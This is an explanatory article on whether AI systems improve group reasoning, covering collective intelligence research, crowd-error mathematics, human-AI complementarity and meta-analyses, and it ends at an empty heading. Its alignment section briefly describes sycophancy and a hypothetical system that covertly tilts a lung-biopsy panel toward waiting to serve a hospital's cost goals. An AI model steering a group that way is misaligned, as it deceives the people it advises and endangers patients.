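# AI systems and human collective intelligence: whether they improve group reasoning, and what alignment that requires

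## What collective intelligence is and how an AI might add to it

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to judge, decide and solve problems, measured against what its members achieve alone. Psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied it in committees, markets, scientific teams and online communities such as Wikipedia. More recently, they have studied how that ability changes when an artificial intelligence (AI) system advises the members, runs their discussion or joins as a participant. Much of the new work concerns large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose.

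Suppose five hospital doctors meet every week to decide which patients with a spot on the lung need a biopsy. The hospital buys an AI system that reads the scans and writes an opinion on each. After a month the panel works faster and the doctors feel surer of their decisions, but neither change shows that the panel has become smarter. To test that, someone would have to take cases whose true diagnosis later became known and compare how many correct decisions were made by the panel with the system, the same panel without it, and the system alone. Even if the panel made more correct decisions with the system than without it, the doctors might have simply adopted the system's answers rather than reasoned better together.

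### Pooling and discussion

A group can reach a joint answer without discussion. In 1907 the English statistician Francis Galton published the results of a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The middle guess of 787 usable tickets was 1,207 pounds, and the dressed ox weighed 1,198. Some visitors guessed far too high and others far too low, but their errors largely cancelled out, as happens when people do not all err in the same direction.

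In a discussion, people trade facts, object to one another's reasons and change their minds, and they may reach an answer that none of them had at the start. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of the field, Cui and Yasseri (2024) reserve "wisdom of crowds" for the pooling of independent judgments and "collective intelligence" for groups whose members interact, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. In *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) use "collective intelligence" for both. Their examples include prediction markets, which combine many traders' bets into one price, and online forums for deliberation. The broader usage fits the subject better because AI systems now play a part in both.

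### The dispute over a general group factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in two studies to see whether groups show the same pattern. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgments and negotiation over limited resources. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

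Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, but the average correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many scores, found one factor that accounted for 43% of the variation, while the next accounted for 18%. A group's score on the first factor, which the researchers labelled *c*, predicted its result at checkers (a correlation of 0.52). Neither the members' average intelligence (0.18) nor the cleverest member's intelligence (0.13) reliably predicted that result. In the second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the first two factors accounted for 44% and 20% of the variation. The final test in that study was an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted how well 63 people did when they worked on the problem alone (0.33), but the average intelligence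 of a group's members did not reliably predict how well the group did.

Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.26) and when they included more women (r = 0.23). The researchers attributed the second correlation largely to women's higher scores on the eyes test. Among the groups that wore badges recording who spoke, *c* was lower when speaking turns were more unequal (r = −0.41).

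The 43% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If five tasks all correlate with one another at 0.28, the first factor will account for about 42% of the variation, and it would account for 20% even if the tasks were unrelated. The factor also fits some tasks far better than others. Squaring the correlations that Woolley and colleagues report for the first study shows that *c* accounts for 74% of the variation in puzzle scores but only 14% in brainstorming and 18% in moral reasoning.

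Credé and Howardson (2017) pursued this objection in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They re-examined six published samples and concluded that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They added that two statistical artefacts may have inflated the correlations: low effort, since a group that hardly tries will do badly at everything, and the nested structure of the data. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) interpreted the objections as being about members' effort and abilities, and replied that the data supported neither one.

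*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) replied with much more data, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted its score better than the members' individual skill or the group's make-up did; a summary by Carnegie Mellon University puts process at about twice the importance of skill. But *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same research team and used its own battery of tests, that only about half had been published, and that most of the work by others that the analysis left out reached different conclusions. Its own experiment favoured two factors over one, although with 85 students in 29 groups it could hardly settle the matter. An earlier meta-analysis, *g versus c* (Rowe,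 Hattie and Hester, 2021), used eight independent samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on further tasks, half of what the original checkers result suggested. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a later paper by defenders of the general factor, reanalyses the same 22 studies and finds a hierarchy with three factors, which it identifies as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

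The dispute matters to anyone building an AI system for groups, because if one general ability lay behind all group work, a system that raised it on puzzles should also help with hiring decisions. The evidence is not strong enough to assume this, so a gain on one kind of task has to be tested again on other kinds. Also, *c* ranks groups against other groups, so a group can score high on it and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

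The two camps disagree less about how to improve a group's performance. Credé, quoted in World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), says leadership, communication and decision-making skills drive a team's performance, and process, meaning how members work together, also carries the most weight in Riedl's data. An AI might change that process, but doing so may not help, because groups with equal speaking turns may do better for reasons that enforcing equal turns would not reproduce.

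### How groups go wrong

In the lung panel example, the radiologist remembers an older scan on which the spot was smaller, and the chest physician knows that the patient worked with asbestos. Each fact seems minor by itself, and neither comes up if the meeting only covers what everybody already knows. Psychologists reproduce this problem of unshared information in the laboratory with a "hidden profile" task, in which members can identify the best option only by combining what each of them privately knows.

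Groups also make poorer use of their members' expertise when communication runs through people who are socially forceful or less reflective, according to research that Cui and Yasseri review. Even when nobody dominates, a group can agree too early. If two people nod at the first plausible option, those with doubts may assume the matter is settled and never raise the objection that would have changed the group's mind.

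Copying is mainly a danger when a group pools its members' estimates. If each visitor to Galton's show had read the earlier tickets before writing one, the 787 tickets would have held far less information than 787 independent guesses. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this effect in 2011 and found that people who saw one another's estimates moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. But Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported in 2017 that estimates improved when people exchanged them through a network with no central figure. This result matters for AI because a system that everybody consults is a central figure in the network.

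### Four roles for an AI

Cui and Yasseri sort AI systems by autonomy and purpose into assistants, teammates, coaches, managers and embodied partners (robots). To understand group reasoning, we need to sort them instead by the point at which they mediate between people.

An adviser is an AI system that each person consults separately. A diagnostic program that helps a radiologist read a scan is an adviser, although Cui and Yasseri class the two as teammates. An adviser fills gaps in people's knowledge and is also supposed to keep them from copying each other. A doctor who already has a second opinion has less need to rely on whichever colleague spoke first. This doesn't work if all the doctors consult the same system, because they then copy the system instead of each other.

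A facilitator manages how a group talks without supplying the answer. Cui and Yasseri describe an AI coach that watches a team at work, infers where members have come to understand the situation differently, and makes a suggestion. In the lung panel, a facilitator would give no view on the scan, but it might ask the physician who has not yet spoken what she knows about the patient, both to draw out unshared information and to limit the influence of dominant voices.

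People who disagree may instead need an AI mediator to draft statements or rephrase messages. Cui and Yasseri give the example of AI interventions that can lower the chance of conflict in online political conversations. A mediator's obvious purpose is to break stalemates, but it should also keep the group from agreeing too early by including the minority's reasons in the draft before the minority gives up. A poor mediator could cause early agreement by writing a smooth text that everyone accepts because it commits them to nothing.

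An AI member of a group contributes its own ideas, arguments or votes. Cui and Yasseri cite research in which mixed teams of people and AI scored higher than all-human teams and kept better track of what was going on around them. An AI member could bring in facts that no person in the group has, or argue against a consensus that formed too quickly, but it could also dominate the discussion. Cui and Yasseri leave open whether several AI members that run on one language model are distinct participants or a single shared resource. The difference matters a lot for pooling, because five votes from one source may contain little more information than one.

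### What the field hopes for and fears

According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, Burton and 27 co-authors from several disciplines expect language models to let more people take part in collective work, through translation and help with writing. They also expect the models to speed up the search for ideas, the summarising of opinions and the finding of consensus. But they worry that people who get their answers from a company's model may stop contributing to Wikipedia or to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, even though the models themselves learn from what people put online. Minority views may also be missing from a model's answers, which can lead readers to believe wrongly that most people agree.

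Cui and Yasseri look more at systems already in use. They draw on a database of 938 examples sorted by field, from bird-watching apps to medical diagnosis, and find that the AI is mostly a technical tool for analysing data while people make the final decisions. The database shows how widely people have tried combining human and AI work, but not how often the combination beat the alternatives, because nobody ran the same projects without the AI for comparison. The review also notes that explanations attached to an AI's advice can make people accept the advice whether or not it is right, and that bringing AI into citizen science, in which volunteers classify images or records for researchers, has reportedly driven volunteers away.

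Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, call complementarity between humans and AI "an empirical achievement" that depends on how people divide the work and how far they rely on the machine. They warn that the same arrangements can produce correlated errors or weaken cooperation. This position is sounder than Cui and Yasseri's 2024 claim that AI combined with human intelligence "leads to superior performance", and it means that how performance is judged matters.

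### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that people with an AI do better than the same people without it. Synergy, which some papers call complementarity or complementary team performance, means that people with an AI do better than both the people alone and the AI alone.

Suppose the lung panel goes through 100 old cases with known diagnoses. The average doctor alone gets 64 right, and the best doctor gets 71. The five doctors get 70 when they discuss the cases, so the panel beats its average member but not its best one. The AI system alone gets 80. If the panel gets 76 with the system, there is augmentation, because the panel gains six cases. There is no synergy, because the system alone gets four more right. A score of 84 would show both, because it is higher than the panel's score alone and the system's score alone.

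A group can show synergy without getting the best available result. Suppose a weaker system gets 60 cases right by itself but notices things the doctors miss, and lifts the panel from 70 to 73. That is synergy, but the panel reached 76 with the stronger system. Whether synergy or augmentation matters more depends on the decision. When a person has to answer for the outcome, as a doctor does, augmentation may be the more useful measure. When a machine could properly decide alone, a group that falls short of synergy makes more errors than the machine would.

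### Alignment towards a group

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and keeps to the limits that the people it serves would endorse. In a group, alignment depends on how the system treats the members and whose goals it serves.

A system's behaviour includes whether it agrees with the senior doctor because she is right or because she is the one asking. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. Behaviour also includes calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Good behaviour can make a system less useful, and a group that insists on knowing when it is dealing with a machine may lose some of the machine's benefits. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying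 the other but both do better if they cooperate. Bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but this advantage disappeared once the players learned that they were facing a bot.

The other question is who the system's principal is, meaning the person or body it acts for. For the lung panel, that might be the doctors, the patients, the hospital that pays for the system or the company that sells it. If the hospital wants fewer biopsies to save money, a system could give frank, polite and well-calibrated answers and still tilt the panel towards waiting through which cases it brings up first. According to the Max Planck Society, Burton's team asks developers to disclose the sources of their training data and submit to outside audits. The doctors would have trouble detecting such a tilt from inside the meeting, which is a good reason to take these requests seriously.

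## What theory says about when an AI improves a group's judgment

An AI can make every member of a group more accurate and still make the group less accurate. People who consult the same system tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors no longer cancel out when the group pools its answers. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges, human or machine, tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. How much error correlation a group can tolerate depends on the group's size, how much accuracy the AI adds, and how the group combines its answers.

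### Averages and the diversity prediction theorem

Suppose three visitors to a livestock show guess the weight of a calf that weighs 100 kilograms. They say 90, 105 and 120, which average 105, so the group is off by 5. Statisticians usually square errors, which makes large misses count for more. The three squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The guesses differ from their own average by 15, 0 and 15, and the squares of those distances average 150. Subtracting 150 from 175 leaves 25, which is the group's squared error.

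The subtraction works for any set of numbers. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of slides by a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the crowd = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

If n people give estimates sᵢ with average c, and the truth is θ, then (c − θ)² = (1/n)Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n)Σ(sᵢ − c)². The last term is the variance of the estimates, which can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that a weaker result holds for any measure that penalizes each extra unit of error more than the last. On such a measure, the average can be expected to beat an answer picked at random from the group.

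Seeking out more varied opinions does not necessarily make a group more accurate, because its members' individual errors may grow too. If the visitor who said 90 had said 60, the variance would have risen from 150 to 650, but the average squared error would also have risen, from 175 to 675. The group's average would be 95, still off by 5. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes a related objection, that ability and diversity do not play symmetric roles in the theorem.

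An AI changes both quantities at once. Suppose the three visitors consult an app that estimates 110 kilograms, and each moves four-fifths of the way towards it. Their guesses become 106, 109 and 112. Two of the three are now closer to the truth, and the average squared error has fallen by about half, from 175 to 87, but the variance has fallen much further, from 150 to 6. The group's average is now 109, so its error has grown from 5 kilograms to 9.

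### What correlation does to a large crowd

Page also gives a formula for the error to expect before anyone has guessed. The crowd's expected squared error has three parts: the square of any bias that everyone shares, the variance of individual estimates divided by n, and (n − 1)/n times their covariance, which measures how far people's errors move together. If there is no shared bias, everyone has the same typical error s, and each pair of people has the same correlation r, the formula reduces to

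variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the crowd's typical error cannot fall below s√r, no matter how large the crowd is.

If 100 people each have a typical error of 20, and the correlation between their errors is 0.05, the variance of their average is 400 × (0.05 + 0.95/100) = 23.8. The crowd's typical error is the square root of that, about 4.9. If all 100 then consult the same AI, each person's typical error might fall to 15 while the correlation rises to 0.40. The variance becomes 225 × (0.40 + 0.60/100) = 91.35, so the crowd's typical error nearly doubles to about 9.6, even though each person's error has fallen by a quarter.

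The result depends on the correlation after people have consulted the AI:

| Correlation after consulting | Crowd's typical error | Compared with 4.9 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.7 | better |
| 0.08 | 4.5 | better |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | slightly worse |
| 0.20 | 6.8 | worse |
| 0.40 | 9.6 | much worse |

The crowd would do as well with the AI as without it if the correlation fell to about 0.097. If the correlation stayed at 0.40, each person's error would have to fall to about 7.7 for the crowd to break even.

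An ordinary AI and sensible users could produce these figures. Suppose the AI's typical error is 22.5, slightly worse than the people's, and unrelated to theirs. If everyone moves 40% of the way towards its answer, individual error falls to 15 and the correlation between people's errors rises to about 0.39. Each person gains from a second opinion, but all 100 answers now contain the AI's mistake, so averaging doesn't cancel it out. If the group recorded everyone's estimate first and then counted the AI as a 101st member, the crowd's error would fall slightly, to about 4.8. The same AI answer can therefore help or harm the group, depending on whether it arrives before or after people record their estimates.

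Small groups have less to lose from sharing an AI. In the worked example, the AI reduces the typical error of a group of three from 12.1 to 11.6, but increases that of a group of four from 10.7 to 11.1. The example also assumes that people have no shared bias, which makes the crowd look more accurate without the AI. If all 100 people had tended to guess 10 too high, their crowd error would have been about 11.1, and an AI that removed this bias would have reduced the error even at a correlation of 0.40. Experiments are needed to measure how far real people's errors converge when they share a system.

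The same limit applies to pooling machines' answers. Page describes a team in the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations by 10%. The team's best single model achieved a 6.8% improvement, and a combination of its 107 models achieved 8.4%. The other 106 models added a useful but small 1.6 percentage points, probably because all the models learned from the same ratings.

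### Majority votes

A group can't average yes-or-no answers in the same way, so it usually votes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two options, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) restates in modern terms. Suppose each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If five doctors are each right in about 64% of biopsy decisions, a majority of them will be right in about 75%, and a majority of 101 such doctors would be right in more than 99%.

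Independence is the theorem's weak premise. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but as the encyclopedia explains, their votes will still be correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared training or a noisy room. Suppose one scan in ten is misleading, and each doctor is right 28% of the time on those scans and 68% on the others. Each doctor is still right 64% of the time overall. But a very large panel would get nearly every ordinary scan right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy would never rise above 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem with more defensible premises, and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

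Even that modest conclusion fails for some patterns of error. Three doctors could each get 64 of 100 cases right, but with exactly one of the others wrong whenever one of them is. Each pair then errs together on 18 cases, so the majority is wrong on 54 and right on only 46, even though the correlation between any two doctors' errors is just 0.22.

An AI that everyone consults is another common cause. If every doctor on a panel adopts the verdict of a system that is right 80% of the time, the majority will also be right 80% of the time, whatever the panel's size. This would improve on the judgment of five independent doctors, whose majority would be right only 75% of the time, but not on that of 101 independent doctors, whose majority would be right more often than the system.

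### Why a weaker judge can still help

The same arithmetic is a reason to add a machine to the group, provided its mistakes differ from people's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested when a person and a machine make a better pair than two people or two machines. They distorted 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object and animal at four levels each, which made 4,800 images. The 145 participants each labelled 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, each in four versions with different amounts of training on distorted pictures, labelled the same images. The participants never saw the machines' answers. A statistical model combined the two sets of answers afterwards.

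In this model, each judge has a hidden score for each of the 16 possible labels. Judges tend to score the true label highest, and more able judges do so more reliably. Two judges' scores for the same label can also be correlated. The model estimates the judges' ability and this correlation from images whose true labels are known. A network reports a probability for every label, but a person reports only one label and a level of confidence, so the model has to infer the rest. For a new image, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each label from the two judges' answers.

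The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Some distorted pictures fooled at least five of the six people who saw them but no more than one of the five networks, and others did the reverse.

In the model, two equally able judges together have √(2/(1 + r)) times the ability of one. A second person with a correlation of 0.7 therefore adds about 8%, while an equally able machine with a correlation of 0.4 adds about 20%. The model also implies that this machine would add about as much as the second person even if it had only four-fifths of a person's ability. It would be wrong more often than the second person, but more likely to be right where the first person is wrong, because the second person mostly knows what the first already knows.

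To benefit from this, the combined system needs some information about which judge to believe when the two disagree. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both judges' confidence and corrected for their usual errors on particular labels, and 63.6% of the time when it had none of that information. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which reuses the images, reports that people beat the machines on the least distorted images and most machines beat people on the most distorted ones, so a rule of always trusting the better judge would have to take the level of distortion into account.

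Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a mixed pair, one person and one machine, beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This is generally harder to achieve than synergy, which only requires the pair to beat each of its own members. Mixed pairs achieved complementarity only when the person's accuracy and the machine's were within a fairly narrow range of each other. A person paired with AlexNet, one of the weaker networks, did not always do better than two people. A large enough gap in ability would have cancelled the mixed pair's advantage even if the errors of people and machines had been completely uncorrelated.

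The model could also learn from thousands of images with known answers, a great advantage over most real groups. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the theoretical part of the 2022 analysis assumes the judges' abilities and correlation are known and examines how uncertainty about such things could make the gains harder to achieve.

### No rule is safe without a track record

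Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability of cancer for 35 patients. For 27 patients they both say 90%, and all 27 have cancer. For three patients the doctor says 90% and the AI says 40%, and for another three the doctor says 40% and the AI says 90%. None of these six has cancer. For the last two patients they both say 40%, and these two patients have cancer.

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 30 patients to whom the doctor gives a 90% chance of cancer, 27 have it, and of the five to whom she gives 40%, two do. The same is true of the AI. If the hospital diagnoses cancer whenever the probability is above 50%, it will get 30 patients right by following either one alone. But if it follows whichever is more confident about each patient, or averages the two probabilities, it will get only 27 right.

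Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fixed rules that turn several judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They proved that such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as even the least accurate judge only if it always follows the same judge, except that it may follow another judge who is completely certain. A probability of 95% is not enough, because a judge who is calibrated over all cases may be badly wrong on the cases where the other judge disagrees.

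The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee that combining judgments will succeed, though it doesn't show that combining usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can guarantee success: independent errors, which nobody can promise when a person and an AI look at the same case, and a record of the outcomes for each combination of the two judges' answers. In the example, a hospital with such a record would notice that patients on whom the judges disagree never have cancer, and could then get 33 of the 35 right, which is better than either judge alone. The exception for certainty also suggests dividing the work so that one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

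*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it proves that a person who uses an AI's advice optimally can never do worse than she would alone. But optimal use requires her to know how much of the advice repeats what she already knows. The larger that overlap, the less she gains, and experts gain less than novices. The paper attributes any failure to people misusing the advice, which includes ignoring the overlap. That seems a little unfair to the doctor, because without a record of how her errors correlate with the AI's, she has no sound way to measure the overlap, however well she reasons.

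Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found an exact limit on error correlation, above which no rule based on two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. The limit they give is not safe to use. Their formula is an approximation for judges who are barely better than chance, yet the paper illustrates it with judges who are right 80% of the time and gives a limit of 0.8. Putting 80% into the formula yields 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. The paper also states that nearly perfect judges need a correlation close to zero, but in its simplified version of the formula the limit rises with accuracy. And under the formula of Steyvers and colleagues, two equally able judges gain something at any correlation below 1, though the gain may be tiny. The paper's general point that correlated errors leave less to gain still holds,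 but it had already been established.

### When everyone buys the same tool

Shared errors can also do damage when people never pool their answers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. The human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

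If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, it does so for both firms. A firm with its own evaluator instead makes a new assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which can either hire the top two names from one meeting or meet again the next day and draw up a new ranking for the second post. Under their assumptions, meeting again is better.

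They proved that however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to adopt whatever the other does, even though both would make better hires on average if neither adopted it. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower, and it doesn't depend on the algorithm failing in unusual conditions. The 100 people in the worked example have the same problem, because each has a good reason to consult the AI and none can see how this affects the average.

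The theorem shows that such an algorithm exists, not that most algorithms are like it. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off, so the danger comes from those only somewhat better than the people they replace. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on how much a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of the kind it models. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models.

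### Answers that nobody had at the start

All these results concern ways of combining answers that the judges already have. Guo and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out discussion in which people produce new answers. Suppose the five doctors on the lung panel vote before their meeting and all five vote against a biopsy. An average, a majority vote and a model weighted by confidence will all return a verdict against it. But once the doctors hear about the older scan and the asbestos, all five may vote for the biopsy. No formula for weighting their first votes could have produced that decision. The same is true of collective Fermi estimation, in which a group estimates an unknown quantity by breaking it into parts.

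## Meta-analyses of people working with an AI

Theory can show when a person and an AI could do better together, but measuring how well people use an AI's answers requires experiments. In most of these experiments, people decide cases with known answers, and some of them see an AI's opinion first. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such experiments and examines which of their features go with better or worse results.

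### Testing the AI alone

An experiment needs three arms to detect synergy: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Letting people make the final decision therefore lowered accuracy by four percentage points compared with using the AI alone. Without the AI-alone arm, a researcher would have reported only the 14-point gain over people alone.

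Each review was either fake or real, so people could change the accuracy only by overriding the AI's answers. The drop in accuracy from 73% to 69% means that, for every 100 reviews, they overrode four more right answers than wrong ones.

The participants had a poor basis for deciding when to override the AI. The original experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), had 25 online workers in each condition. The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, but 10 of the 30 reviews were of two types on which it did much worse. If the AI got 18 of the other 20 right, it must have got only about four of those 10 right. Beside each of the 10, some participants also saw a note giving the AI's accuracy on reviews of that type. Across three tasks, the researchers found that such notes could help people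 catch the AI's failures and rely on it more elsewhere.

### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had all three arms. They found 106, with 370 effect sizes (measured differences between arms). They used Hedges' g to compare results from tasks scored in different ways. This measure expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

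On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so there was augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI would beat about 74% of people without one. But there was no synergy, because people with an AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Both results depended heavily on whether the AI or the people were better at the task. When the AI was better, as it was for 249 of the 370 effect sizes, augmentation was 0.74 and synergy was −0.54. When people were better, augmentation was 0.40 and synergy was 0.46. The AI therefore helped people most on the tasks where adding people made its results worse. An experiment without an AI-alone arm would show the large benefit but not the loss.

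Synergy also depended on the kind of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, in which people chose between options or gave a number, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, with only 34 effect sizes and a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), overstates this evidence when it says combinations are often better than people or AI alone at creative tasks, including summarising social media posts. The paper's preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), describes an experiment in which people edited an AI's summaries of posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote unaided scored 5.8.

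The results behind these averages vary widely. For synergy, an estimated 97.7% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) was beyond what sampling error would explain. Among 315 results from decision tasks scored on accuracy, people with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44%. Some of those results will be due to chance, but synergy is clearly not rare. A hospital or firm can't tell from the average whether its own combination of people and AI will achieve it.

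### Misplaced reliance

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The result depends on whether people follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Some people rely on it too much and stop looking for other information, while others rely on it too little because they dislike automation. Either mistake can make the combination less accurate than the person or the AI alone.

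Cabrera and colleagues' participants also classified pictures of birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This would explain why synergy appeared when people alone outperformed the AI, but the meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis directly.

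*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined people's decisions to override an AI that was right 75% of the time. Their overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Random overrides would reject three right answers for every wrong one, so the participants may have done little better than chance. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

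People can do much better with an AI's advice if its stated confidence helps them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people who were right 53% to 57% of the time received advice from AIs that were right 66% of the time but differed in how informative their confidence was. After the advice, people were right 67% to 78% of the time, and they did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. Users of another AI, which was right only 55% of the time, also reached 78%. Each condition had only 21 to 23 people, but the results suggest that Vaccaro and colleagues may have found no overall benefit from displaying an AI's confidence because the figure helps little if it is just as high when the AI is wrong.

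Another approach is to divide the work beforehand, so that people don't have to decide case by case whether to trust the AI or themselves. The preprint describes an AI that learned to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. It classified the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person, and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. However, only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

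### The same question for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, returned to the question with an almost entirely new set of experiments, all on generative systems.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
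| Arms required | people, AI, both together | people, both together |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64, from 370 effect sizes | 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23, from 370 effect sizes | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |
| I² for augmentation | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| I² for synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The overall pattern did not change. Synergy looks worse in the 2026 estimate, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely, and removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the 2026 loss to −0.20. The new figure weakens the evidence for an encouraging trend in the earlier data, where average synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. More capable AI alone has evidently not solved the problem.

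The rules for including experiments did change. In 2024 every experiment had to test the AI alone, so both averages came from the same experiments. In 2026 this arm was optional, and only 54 of 451 experiments had it. The augmentation figure of 0.53 therefore describes 420 papers, while the synergy figure describes a small subset that may differ from the rest. In both meta-analyses, augmentation was also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers are less likely to publish failures. The synergy results showed no significant sign of this, so the gain over people working alone is more likely to be exaggerated than the shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone.

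Dividing the work was now associated with both higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and higher synergy (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and they tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Testing ten features that had no effect would give about a 27% chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. The result is a good reason to run trials that randomly assign people to divided or undivided work, but it does not show that dividing work creates synergy.

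The researchers also used AI agents for most of the reviewing. One OpenAI model screened 15,495 records and kept 2,403. Another read those papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. The system repeats the process on a schedule, so its estimates will change as new papers appear. At each stage, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves and had an Anthropic model check another 30. The Anthropic model's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it rechecked. But with a sample of only 30, almost 10% of all papers could still contain such errors, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The two meta-analyses agree, which is some reassurance because people extracted the numbers for the first.

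### Did people have a chance to learn?

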